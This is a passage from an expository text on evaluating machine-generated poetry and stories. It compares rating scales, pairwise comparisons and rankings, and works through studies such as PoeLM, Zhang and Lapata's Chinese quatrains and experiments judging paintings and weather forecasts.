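The basic formula leaves no room for ties. One solution, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Another is to predict ties as well. In Rao and Kupper's version from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two texts falls below a threshold. Davidson's version from 1970 adds a number δ for how common ties are in general:

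P(tie) = δ√(pᵢpⱼ) / (pᵢ + pⱼ + δ√(pᵢpⱼ))

With δ at 1, two texts of equal strength tie a third of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, they tie 29 per cent of the time, the stronger text wins 57 per cent and the weaker wins 14 per cent. In both versions ties are most likely between texts of similar strength, so a tie is evidence that two texts are close in strength, but it doesn't show whether they are both good.

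### Poets, volunteers and a program

In *PoeLM*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write formal verse in Spanish and Basque without using any poems. They divided ordinary text into phrases and labelled each with its number of syllables and final sound, and from this the model learned to write phrases of a given length and rhyme. For each poem, they generated 3,000 candidates, removed those that broke the rules of the form or repeated themselves, and kept the one that the model scored as most fluent.

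For the human evaluation, the researchers took the first lines of 50 Spanish poems and compared three completions of each: the original by a renowned poet, one by a volunteer without expertise in poetry, and one by the program. The volunteers had about five minutes per poem, though the researchers did not enforce the limit and some volunteers went slightly over.

The judges were also volunteers, all native Spanish speakers with a university education who knew the basics of formal verse but were not experts. Some had written poems for the study, but nobody ranked their own. They received the poems in random order and ranked them from best to worst. They also received the required rhyme scheme, because the volunteers' poems, unlike the others, might contain rhyming mistakes.

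The first table gives the percentage of rankings in which the writer on the left came ahead of the writer at the top.

| | Poet | Lay writer | PoeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | – | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Lay writer | 46.0% | – | 60.7% |
| PoeLM | 37.3% | 39.3% | – |

The second shows how often each writer took each place.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 44.0% | 28.6% | 27.3% |
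| Lay writer | 36.7% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| PoeLM | 19.3% | 38.0% | 42.7% |

The program came last most often, but it beat the renowned poets in more than a third of the rankings. The lay writers did almost as well as the poets, which Ormazabal and colleagues attribute to lay judges preferring plainer language.

The two tables agree. With a rank score of 1 for first place among three, 0.5 for second and 0 for third, the poets average 0.440 + 0.5 × 0.286, or about 0.58, the lay writers 0.53 and the program 0.38. These scores match the average win rates in the first table. The poets won 54.0 per cent of comparisons with lay writers and 62.7 per cent with the program, an average of 58.3 per cent. The lay writers averaged 53.3 per cent and the program 38.3 per cent.

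The pairwise results also fit the Bradley–Terry model. Set the program's strength at 1. The poets beat it by 62.7 to 37.3, which are odds of about 1.68, and the lay writers beat it by 60.7 to 39.3, or about 1.54. With these strengths, the poets should beat the lay writers 1.68 / (1.68 + 1.54) = 52 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 54. Fitting all three results together gives strengths of about 1.72 for the poets, 1.50 for the lay writers and 1 for the program:

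| Comparison | Actual result | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Poet ahead of lay writer | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Poet ahead of PoeLM | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Lay writer ahead of PoeLM | 60.7% | 60.1% |

Three judges ranked each of the 50 sets, and in these 150 rankings the poets beat the lay writers 81 times and lost 69 times. If judges had no preference between the two, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the poets' share runs from about 46 to 62 per cent, so the study doesn't show whether these judges preferred renowned poets to people writing for five minutes or liked both equally.

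This calculation treats the 150 rankings as independent, but judges who rank the same three poems are reacting to the same good or bad lines, so the true uncertainty is larger. This matters most for the program, which lost to the poets in 94 of the 150 rankings. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven in about one in 400 studies if the rankings were independent, but in about one in 14 if the three judges of each set had always agreed, because there would then be only 50 separate results. The judges did disagree, so the true figure is between these two, and the program's disadvantage is probably real.

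The judges also ranked a fourth poem, not shown in the two tables, which a volunteer had picked from six of the program's best candidates. It placed above the poets' poems in 41.3 per cent of rankings and above the lay writers' poems in 42.7 per cent, slightly more often than the poem the program chose automatically.

The volunteer's pick beat the program's in 38 per cent of rankings, lost in 26 per cent and tied in 36 per cent. The ties came from the 18 of 50 sets in which the volunteer and the program had picked the same poem. Picking at random from six would give about eight matches, so the program's measure of fluency partly matched the volunteers' taste. When the two picks differed, the volunteer's won 57 of 96 rankings. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the benefit of having a person choose is uncertain.

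### Which poem seems most human?

Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, used ranking to test whether better instructions make machine poems seem more human. They gave GPT-5.2 a human poem and asked it to write a new one in the voice of a poet of a specified age. A second version of the prompt added five instructions: keep close to the original's length, vary the length of the lines, use fewer connecting words such as "and", end lines in different ways, and allow small departures from standard spacing.

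Five native speakers majoring in Korean literature judged 40 sets of poems without knowing the sources. Each set contained a human poem, an ordinary machine poem and a machine poem written with extra instructions, in random order. The judges ranked the three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. First place earned 2 points, second 1 and third none, so each kind of poem could get at most 80 points from each judge.

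| Judge | Ordinary machine poems | Machine poems with extra instructions | Human poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 46 | 43 |
| 2 | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| 3 | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| 4 | 26 | 45 | 49 |
| 5 | 26 | 43 | 51 |
| Average | 26.2 | 45.0 | 48.8 |

Dividing the averages by 80 gives rank scores of 0.33, 0.56 and 0.61. All five judges placed the ordinary machine poems lowest overall, and the first judge gave the instructed ones more points than the human poems. Park and colleagues added up the five judges' points within each set before testing the differences, so they didn't treat five opinions of the same poem as separate poems. The human and instructed poems both scored significantly higher than the ordinary ones. They didn't differ significantly from each other, but as the researchers note, this doesn't prove they are equal.

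The judges ranked the poems by how human they seemed, not by how good they were. A dull poem with odd spacing could rank first because it looked like a person might have written it. Ordinary GPT-5.2 poems were also usually longer than the human ones, so judges may have learned to spot them by length. The extra instructions clearly made the poems seem more human, but the study doesn't show whether readers would enjoy them more.

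Borda totals also don't show how often one group of poems beat another. Many combinations of first, second and third places add up to the same total, so the human poems' average of 48.8 can't be used to work out how often they beat the instructed poems. A table of head-to-head results like PoeLM's would show this.

### Good or merely better

A comparison produces a winner even when every poem is bad, so PoeLM's results don't show whether the judges thought any of the poems were good. Researchers also can't use rank scores to measure progress from one study to the next, since a program that scores 0.38 against renowned poets might score 0.8 against older programs.

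Even within one study, a rank score depends on which other texts are ranked. The lay writers in the PoeLM study scored 0.53, slightly above the midpoint of 0.5. Without the program's poems in the ranking, the same lay poems would score 0.46, slightly below the midpoint, because only their 46 per cent against the poets would count. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for uneven opposition, but the strengths it estimates are still relative to the other texts.

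One remedy is to let judges rate the pair as a whole. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, people who preferred neither of two recordings could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of just calling a tie. But someone who slightly prefers one of two terrible poems may still choose it without reporting that both are terrible. Asking a separate question about each poem, such as whether it is worth reading, would avoid this.

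### Reasons and costs

A ranking, like a single mark for a whole poem, doesn't show why readers preferred one poem to another. The PoeLM researchers could only guess why the lay writers did so well, because a preference for plain language, a dislike of old-fashioned subjects or luck could have produced the same rankings.

Short explanations from judges can help researchers interpret a ranking. In the TwitSong study, sonnets built from the most negative tweets won 27 per cent of their comparisons, while those built from arbitrary tweets won 41 per cent. The judges' comments suggested why, as many complained that the negative poems were depressing, angry or crude. Without these comments, Lamb and colleagues might have concluded that the lines fitted together badly. However, comments take time to read and sort, and people don't always know why they like something.

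Researchers can also ask judges to compare works on each quality separately. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, judges first gave an overall preference, which they could not change afterwards, and then compared the same recordings on six specific qualities. If the specific questions had come first, judges might have adjusted their overall preference to match their answers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, general readers compared human writing with that of prompted models. They clearly preferred the models' writing quality but had no clear preference on faithfulness to an author's style, a difference that would have been missed by asking only which text was better.

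Each extra question multiplies the number of judgements needed, which already grows quickly with the number of texts. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten poems and 4,950 for a hundred. Belz and Kow had 11 sources of weather forecasts, which make 55 pairs. Comparing each pair once on each of 22 dates took 1,210 judgements, whereas scoring every forecast once would have taken 242. Each comparison also meant reading two texts.

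Researchers can reduce the work in several ways. PoeLM's judges compared only poems with the same first line, which kept every ranking short and made the comparison fairer. Best–worst choice gets more information from each set. Researchers can also leave out many pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to fill the gaps, but the remaining comparisons must connect all the texts. If judges compare sonnets only with sonnets and haiku only with haiku, it is impossible to calculate from their choices whether the best haiku beats the best sonnet. The model also cannot assign a finite strength to a poem that wins every comparison, because the fit keeps improving as the poem's estimated strength rises.

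### When preferences go in circles

Suppose a judge cares equally about sound, imagery and sense, and prefers whichever of two poems is better on at least two of them. Three poems compare as follows:

| | Sound | Imagery | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem X | best | worst | middle |
| Poem Y | middle | best | worst |
| Poem Z | worst | middle | best |

A judge comparing three poems in pairs may find that X beats Y on sound and sense, Y beats Z on sound and imagery, and Z beats X on imagery and sense. If the judge follows the sensible rule of choosing whichever poem is better on two of the three qualities, no order from best to worst matches all three choices.

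A group can produce the same result even if each person is consistent. If the three columns are the rankings of three judges instead of three qualities, two of the judges prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each poem a single strength, and these strengths always imply an order or a tie. In this example it would give all three poems the same strength and predict an even chance for each choice, although every choice is certain. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) identifies the assumption of a consistent order as the main reason the model fails on such data, and develops a version in which particular pairs can depart from what their strengths predict. This version needs more comparisons to estimate.

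*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a simple test for consistency. In a Bradley–Terry model, the logarithms of the odds around any loop of three add up to zero, because each strength appears once on top and once underneath:

ln(pₓ/pᵧ) + ln(pᵧ/p_z) + ln(p_z/pₓ) = 0

For PoeLM, the loop from poets to lay writers to the program and back gives 0.160 + 0.433 − 0.518, or about 0.08. If each had beaten the next by 60 to 40 in a circle, the total would have been 1.22. The overall results therefore show no sign of a cycle. But each judge had to put the poems in a single order, which would hide any circular preferences that judge had. Separate pairwise choices can reveal them.

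For *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), researchers used existing ratings of chatbot answers to build sets of cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They compared one pair of answers on honesty, for example, and the next on helpfulness, and kept the combinations that formed a cycle. This shows how easily a cycle can arise when the standard changes between comparisons. Because the researchers built these cycles on purpose, their number doesn't show how often cycles occur in readers' judgements of poetry.

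## The same texts rated and ranked

When one study rates sonnets and another ranks haiku, their results can differ because of the poems, the judges or the questions. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers have to use both methods on the same texts. Few have done this with poems or stories. The most careful experiments use other material, such as weather forecasts and paintings, and their results may not apply to literature.

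### Three hundred Chinese quatrains

Zhang and Lapata had their judges score each quatrain from 1 to 5 on four qualities and also rank the poems against one another for overall quality. The paper calls all 30 judges experts. Twenty-seven were professional or amateur poets, and three were students of Chinese literature who had taken at least one class on composing poetry.

The researchers drew 30 sets of three keywords. For each set they collected five poems with five characters to a line and five with seven, for a total of 300 poems. A human poet wrote one poem in each group of five, and the others came from four systems: the researchers' own program, a program that treats each line as a translation of the line before, a program that builds poems by summarising existing ones, and a baseline that picks stock phrases at random to suit the keywords. The last column of the table gives the rank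 score, the share of the other poems that a poem beat.

| Length | Source | Fluency | Coherence | Meaningfulness | Poeticness | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five characters | Human poets | 4.31 | 3.81 | 3.61 | 3.29 | 0.79 |
| | Zhang and Lapata's program | 4.01 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.73 |
| | Translation program | 2.81 | 2.47 | 2.33 | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| | Random phrases | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.31 |
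| | Summary program | 1.97 | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Seven characters | Human poets | 4.19 | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| | Zhang and Lapata's program | 3.44 | 3.12 | 3.02 | 2.68 | 0.64 |
| | Translation program | 3.01 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 0.53 |
| | Random phrases | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.93 | 1.71 | 0.26 |
| | Summary program | 1.91 | 2.33 | 1.98 | 1.73 | 0.22 |

On the five-character poems, the human poets scored significantly higher than the program on all four qualities, but their lead in the ranking, 0.79 to 0.73, was not significant. On the seven-character poems, they were significantly ahead on every scale and in the ranking. Someone who saw only the ranking might therefore think that the program had caught up with human poets at the shorter length, despite its lower scores.

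The scales and the rankings differ only on whether the human lead on the shorter poems could be due to chance. Both methods put the human poems first, and both show a smaller lead on the five-character poems than on the seven-character ones. On the scales, the lead was between 0.30 and 0.63 points for five-character poems and between 0.75 and 0.89 for seven-character poems. The rank scores imply an average place of 1.84 for the human five-character poems and 2.08 for the program's. For seven-character poems, the average places were 1.64 and 2.44.

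One possible reason is that a ranking doesn't record how much better one text is than another. Suppose a judge reads ten pairs of quatrains and rates the human poem two points higher in six of them and the program's poem one point higher in the other four. The human poems then lead by an average of 0.8 points on the scale, which looks like a much bigger difference than their six wins to four in the ranking.

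The ranking may also have used too few judgements to detect a small lead. A poem's rank score averages its results against all four rivals, so the comparison between the human poem and the program's poem makes up only a quarter of it. If both did equally well against the three weaker systems, a gap of 0.06 means that the human poem beat the program's about 62 per cent of the time. If the human poems did better against the weaker systems, the figure is lower. A split of 62 to 38 reaches the usual level of statistical significance only with about 67 independent comparisons, and Zhang and Lapata don't report how many judges ranked each set of poems.

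The ranking was not always the less sensitive method. In the seven-character results, the researchers' program led the translation program by 0.11 in the ranking, a significant gap, but their scores for meaningfulness, 3.02 and 2.73, did not differ significantly.

The ranking was also for overall quality, which none of the four scales measured. The judges may have valued something the scales miss, such as a fresh image, and the program's poems may have had more of it. But if so, it is odd that the human poets ranked so far ahead on the seven-character poems. The simplest explanation is that the human poets had a real but modest lead at the shorter length, which was detectable in the scores but indistinguishable from chance in the ranking. A fifth scale for overall quality would have tested this directly.

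### Finnish poems in dialect

The Finnish dialect experiment mentioned earlier appears at first to show a full reversal between the two methods. Hämäläinen, Partanen and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity*, had a program respell the ten computer-generated poems in three dialects without reordering or replacing any words. The researchers expected dialect to raise readers' opinion of the poems, because people don't expect dialect from a machine.

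Twenty native speakers recruited on a university campus took part in the rating experiment. Each person read all ten poems on paper, in random order and in one randomly chosen version of each, so about five people judged each version. They said whether each text was a poem and then answered six questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Standard Finnish | South Karelia | Ingria | Southwest Finland |
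|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a poem? (yes) | 87.2% | 82.6% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Typical of a poem | 2.85 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| Understandable | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Good language | 3.51 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| Evokes images | 3.57 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Evokes emotions | 2.94 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Liking | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 2.61 |

Standard Finnish scored highest on every question. Hämäläinen and colleagues suspect a familiarity bias, in which people prefer the kind of language they know best. The campus drew people from all over Finland, so standard Finnish was the variety they shared, and the dialect program had learned from recordings of speakers born mostly in the nineteenth century. The table lists the dialects from the closest to standard Finnish to the most distant, and the scores for understandability and good language fall in that order. The other scores follow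 it less closely. The last three averages are identical for Ingria and Southwest Finland, which may be a copying error.

In the second experiment, ten other native speakers saw the standard version and a dialect version of the same poem side by side and chose which one better fitted each of six words. Five people judged each of the ten poems, which gave 50 comparisons.

| Word | Standard Finnish | Dialect | No answer |
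|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Original | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Poem-like | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Emotive | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Artificial | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Fluent | 74% | 24% | 2% |

If the 50 comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as the one for "creative" about 3 per cent of the time, and as uneven as the one for "original" about 20 per cent of the time. Each person made several comparisons, so the real uncertainty is larger. The link between dialect and creativity is probably real, but the link between dialect and originality may be due to chance.

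The two questionnaires hardly conflict on the questions that are roughly the same in both. Standard Finnish did better on good language in the ratings and on fluency in the comparison, and it led slightly on emotions in both. The standard version was also rated as more like a poem, though the comparison was almost even on this question. The apparent reversal comes from "creative" and "original", which the rating questionnaire did not include.

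The side-by-side layout may still have had its own effect. When two versions of a poem differ only in dialect, a reader asked which is more creative can judge only by the dialect. Someone who reads only the dialect version might not consider dialect when judging creativity. Hämäläinen and colleagues raise this possibility, and another group scoring single poems for creativity would have settled it.

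### Stories by small and large models

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, compared rating with a third kind of judgement, using stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Judges scored the stories on a five-point scale. They also compared pairs of writers instead of pairs of stories, using a new method in which a judge reads a fixed amount of writing from two sources and then estimates the probability of preferring one source to the other.

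The researchers decided in advance that a good method should produce five results. Three were that readers would prefer each model to the next smaller one. The other two came from earlier work, which had found that readers could tell human writing from the smallest model's but not from the largest model's. The new method produced all five. The ratings produced two, even though the researchers had collected enough of them to detect small differences. For instance, the ratings showed no significant difference between the two largest models, and they put the largest model significantly above the human writers.

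This counts against ratings only if the expectations were right. Readers may have preferred the largest model's stories to the human ones, and then the ratings were correct and the new method missed that preference. The expectation that a larger model writes better stories is more solid, and the ratings matched it poorly.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that average ratings can put two programs in the wrong order even when a judge sees all the steps of the scale as equal. The cause is rounding. Suppose a judge's impressions run continuously from 0 to 5, and the judge rounds each one up to get a score:

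| | True impressions | True average | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 2.9 and 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Program Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

Rounding can give Y the higher average even though the judge thinks X is better, but only when the true averages are less than one point apart. Most leads in studies of poetry are that small. But the order flips only if rounding consistently favours one program, and over many varied texts most of its effect should cancel out.

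They don't recommend choosing between single texts either. A program that writes slightly better stories than its rival six times in ten and gibberish the other four would win 60 per cent of its comparisons, yet few people would want to use it. An average score would show the problem, because the gibberish would get a 1.

### Scores that become preferences

Researchers sometimes collect only scores and derive preferences from them. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Correctness* to build WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts for testing whether AI systems can recognise good writing. Two-thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which include fiction and poetry as well as speeches, product reviews and other practical writing.

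Eleven people from a professional annotation service scored the texts. The paper calls them experts because they had passed a test in criticising creative writing, and they also trained for eight hours. They gave each text a score from 0 to 3:

- *0* meant that the text was incoherent or off the subject.
- *1* meant that it followed a rigid formula.
- *2* meant that it was competent but predictable.
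- *3* meant that it was creative enough to publish.

The researchers then paired the texts. They kept a pair only if at least two of three judges agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or in some other distracting way.

Suppose all three judges give one story a 3 and another a 2. The pair goes into the collection with the first story marked as preferred. The entry would be the same if they had given the second story a 0, so it doesn't record the size of the gap. It doesn't record the level of the scores either, since a pair scored 1 and 0 is recorded the same way as a pair scored 3 and 2. The collection leaves out pairs with equal scores and pairs on which the judges were divided or saw only a slight difference.

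Dropping these pairs makes sense for a test that needs a correct answer, but it makes taste look more settled than it is. A direct comparison would have been most useful in the close and disputed cases, because a judge who gives two stories a 2 may still clearly prefer one.

Nobody in this process chose between two texts; the preferences were derived from the scores. Fourteen language models that did choose agreed with those preferences only 53.9 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. A model specially trained to predict human preferences agreed with 81.8 per cent of the English ones, which suggests that the derived preferences are not random. But without human choices between the same texts, it is hard to say what a good result would be. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has since reused 263 of the pairs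 as expert preferences in its own test of model judges.

### Weather forecasts, furniture and faces

Researchers have compared the two methods more thoroughly on factual texts. Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one experiment used rating scales and the other used their preference sliders, but both used texts from the same systems and asked about the same two qualities. The texts were weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short descriptions that picked out one piece of furniture or one face from a group of pictures, and introductions to Wikipedia articles in which programs chose how to refer to a person (for example, by full name, surname or "he").

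The table shows how closely judges agreed, measured by Kendall's W, which is higher when their orderings of the systems are more alike. It also shows how many pairs of systems differed significantly under each method.

| Texts | Quality | W, ratings | W, comparisons | Differences found, ratings | Differences found, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
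| Wikipedia | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Descriptions | Clarity | 0.471 | 0.573 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Descriptions | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparisons found 157 differences in all, while ratings found 115. The exception was the fluency of the Wikipedia texts, for which ratings did better on every measure. Belz and Kow suggest this may be partly because judges compared each of those texts only with the human original.

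However, there were often more comparisons than ratings. The forecast experiments used 484 ratings and 1,210 comparisons, and the description experiments used 896 ratings and 3,136 comparisons. More judgements would reveal more differences under either method. Only the Wikipedia experiments used equal numbers, 300 of each, and there comparisons found 50 differences and ratings found 46. The judges also differed in the forecast experiments, where university staff did the ratings and current and recent linguistics students did the comparisons.

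The evidence on strict and lenient judges is more convincing. Judges rated the furniture and face descriptions by moving a pointer along a line without numbers. They used the line so differently that clarity scores varied more between judges than between systems. In the comparisons, this effect of the judge almost disappeared. On fluency, however, the judges agreed on the order of the systems about equally well under both methods. They had similar opinions but used different parts of the line to express them. Standardising each judge's scores would probably have removed much of this variation without any comparisons.

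These comparisons also recorded how strongly judges preferred one text to the other, so they kept some of the information about how far apart the texts were, which a ranking of poems loses. The experiments are therefore better evidence for comparing texts than for ranking them. Judges can also agree fairly easily on whether a forecast is clear, because its readers all need the same information, whereas readers of poems want different things, and comparing poems cannot remove those differences in taste.

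### Comparing texts and giving them numbers

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, combined comparison with a scale that has no top. They took 100 short texts from each of three programs that put structured data into words, and had three online workers judge each text in three ways:

- *Ratings* ran from 1 to 6.
- *Magnitude estimation* gave judges a reference sentence with a fixed number attached. If the number was 100 and a text seemed twice as good, it got 200.
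- *RankME* used the same kind of numbers, but judges saw the texts from all the programs together and scored them relative to one another.

The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is near 0 when judges' scores have nothing in common and reaches 1 when they match. These are the results when judges answered one question at a time:

| Quality | Ratings | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
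|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Comparison helped most with naturalness, the vaguest of the three criteria, and made almost no difference to informativeness, which judges could check against the data. If the same holds for poems, comparison should help judges more with emotional effect than with rhyme.

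But the layout of the questionnaire mattered at least as much as the method. When judges answered all three questions on one page, agreement on overall quality fell to 0.02 for ratings and 0.10 for RankME. In the same layout, ratings produced the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93 compared with 0.72 for RankME.

Methods with higher agreement didn't always find more differences between the programs. Of the three methods, only RankME separated all three programs on overall quality, but only magnitude estimation did so on informativeness. RankME found no significant differences on naturalness.

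Novikova and colleagues also tested whether the distances between RankME scores affected the final order. They reduced the scores to wins, losses and ties and fed these into TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates each program's strength from such results. With 100 texts from each program, TrueSkill put the programs in the same order as the full scores on all three qualities, though with only three programs there were few ways for the order to change.

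### Advertisements and paintings

Two studies from 2026 collected both ratings and rankings from people who work in the arts, but neither used poems or stories. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 independent creative professionals to judge AI-generated advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop applications. The last two contain words, but the judges assessed them as designs.

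For each request, judges saw the work of four AI models. They first chose between every pair and explained their choices. Then they scored each piece from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the request, how usable it was and how appealing it looked. The results for early ideas for advertising images show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Comparisons won | Following the request | Usability | Visual appeal |
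|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 58% | 3.50 | 3.03 | 2.93 |
| Gemini 3 Image | 51% | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.20 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 46% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| Flux 2 Pro | 45% | 3.27 | 3.03 | 3.23 |

GPT Image 1.5 won the most comparisons and had the lowest score for visual appeal. Each average rests on about 30 scores, so the gaps in appeal could be chance. But Hopkins and colleagues conclude from the judges' comments that professionals first ruled out work they couldn't use, then favoured whatever followed the request best, and decided close contests on appeal. GPT Image 1.5 followed the request best. A simple average of the three scores would not have shown these priorities. Zhang and Lapata's judges may also have weighed their four qualities unequally when they ranked poems for overall quality.

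Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, made the most closely matched comparison of the two methods. They collected 150 Chinese paintings: 50 of flowers and birds, 50 of landscapes and 50 of figures. Each group had its own five experts, all specialists in traditional Chinese painting from fine-arts academies. The experts scored every painting in their group from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the group's 1,225 possible pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

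The researchers used Elo, a method for rating chess players, to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking. They then measured agreement among the experts with Kendall's W, which averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of group and quality. The experts used the rating scale differently, although all of them had studied reference paintings that illustrated each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 per cent for one expert to 81 per cent for another.

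Two features of the design favoured comparisons. The experts always scored first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. And for each quality, an expert compared each painting about 24 times but scored it only once, so a mistake in one comparison mattered less than a mistake in a score. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that a painting with a 4 beat a painting with a 3. All five experts agreed on 28.7 per cent of pairs in the converted scores, against 42.4 per cent in the direct comparisons. Comparisons therefore kept an advantage, though the test counts equal scores as ties, which may make the ratings look coarser than the experts' opinions were.

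The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about seven. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the whole panel's. Three experts' scores took less than an hour and a half combined and correlated 0.91 with the panel's. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each method has its own panel ranking and three experts are more than half of the panel. Still, a researcher with limited money might learn more by hiring extra people to score texts than by asking a few to compare them.

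Because comparisons give only relative results, Zhao and colleagues used the scores to fix the scale. For each group and quality, they chose up to six paintings that the experts largely agreed scored about 2, 3 or 4. They kept these paintings near their scores and used the comparisons to order the rest. The results were nearly identical whether they used Elo or a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. Without the fixed paintings, the two methods produced clearly different scores.

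The same combination could work for poems, but it would take a lot of time for stories. An expert can compare two paintings in under half a minute. At ten minutes per story, a judge would need about eight hours to score 50 stories, and about 200 hours to compare 612 pairs if they reread both stories each time. Fewer pairs might be enough. When Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare all 1,225 pairs and then discarded some of its answers at random, the ranking stayed nearly the same with well under half of them left.

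## Expert judges, lay judges and language models

The painting experts used the rating scale very differently but largely agreed on which paintings were better. Experts and lay judges of poetry, however, can disagree about which poems are better. When they do, standardising scores or using pairwise choices will not remove the disagreement, and a researcher may get opposite results depending on which group they recruit.

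### Beginners ahead of professionals

Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, tested four published schemes for judging creative programs. Each scheme divides creativity into two or three qualities, such as novelty and value. The researchers tried the schemes on poems written by people, because they could pick poems of known standing and check whether each scheme put the best ones first.

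The researchers collected 90 contemporary poems in English, each 5 to 20 lines long. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a long-established American magazine that publishes many of the most acclaimed poets. Thirty came from 15 lesser-known online magazines, which pay five to ten dollars a poem. The last thirty came from the newcomers' section of an online forum where people criticise each other's work. A moderator described one poem in this section as "dreadfully bad beginner's doggerel", and the researchers left out any newcomer's poem that a moderator had praised.

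The judges were people in the United States who did small paid tasks on the website Crowdflower. They read six poems at a time and answered the questions from one scheme. Each poem received 20 responses for each scheme. For each criterion, judges said how far they agreed with one favourable and one unfavourable statement. For quality, these were "This is a high quality poem" and "I don't think this is a very good poem". Reversing the second answer and combining it with the first gave a score from −4 to +4. This is a Likert scale in the strict sense, though it has only two statements.

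| Quality judged | *Poetry* | Small magazines | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality (resembles other poems) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Liking | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Willingness to spend time on it | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| Author's imagination | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Author's understanding of poetry | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.68 |
| Author's skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
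| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Value | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The beginners scored highest on seven of the nine qualities. The differences in imagination and value could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Only the novelty scores matched the researchers' expectations, with the poems from *Poetry* ahead.

The judges could tell the groups apart, and they preferred the beginners. Careless judges would not produce this pattern, because random answers would give all three groups about the same score. Adding test questions and bonus payments did not change the pattern.

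Judges responded to the same two statements for quality and value in the table, but the beginners averaged 1.40 for quality and only 0.72 for value. The two measures came from different schemes. In the scheme that measured value, judges also had to say whether the poem was clichéd, which may have made them less generous to beginners. The two schemes may also have had different judges.

Lamb and colleagues suspected that the poems from *Poetry* were too difficult. These poems often allude to other works and imply things without stating them, and the magazine publishes a discussion guide. An untrained reader might find such difficulty more off-putting than the clumsiness of a beginner's poem. The difficulty would also explain the result for novelty if judges called a poem unlike others when they could not make sense of it.

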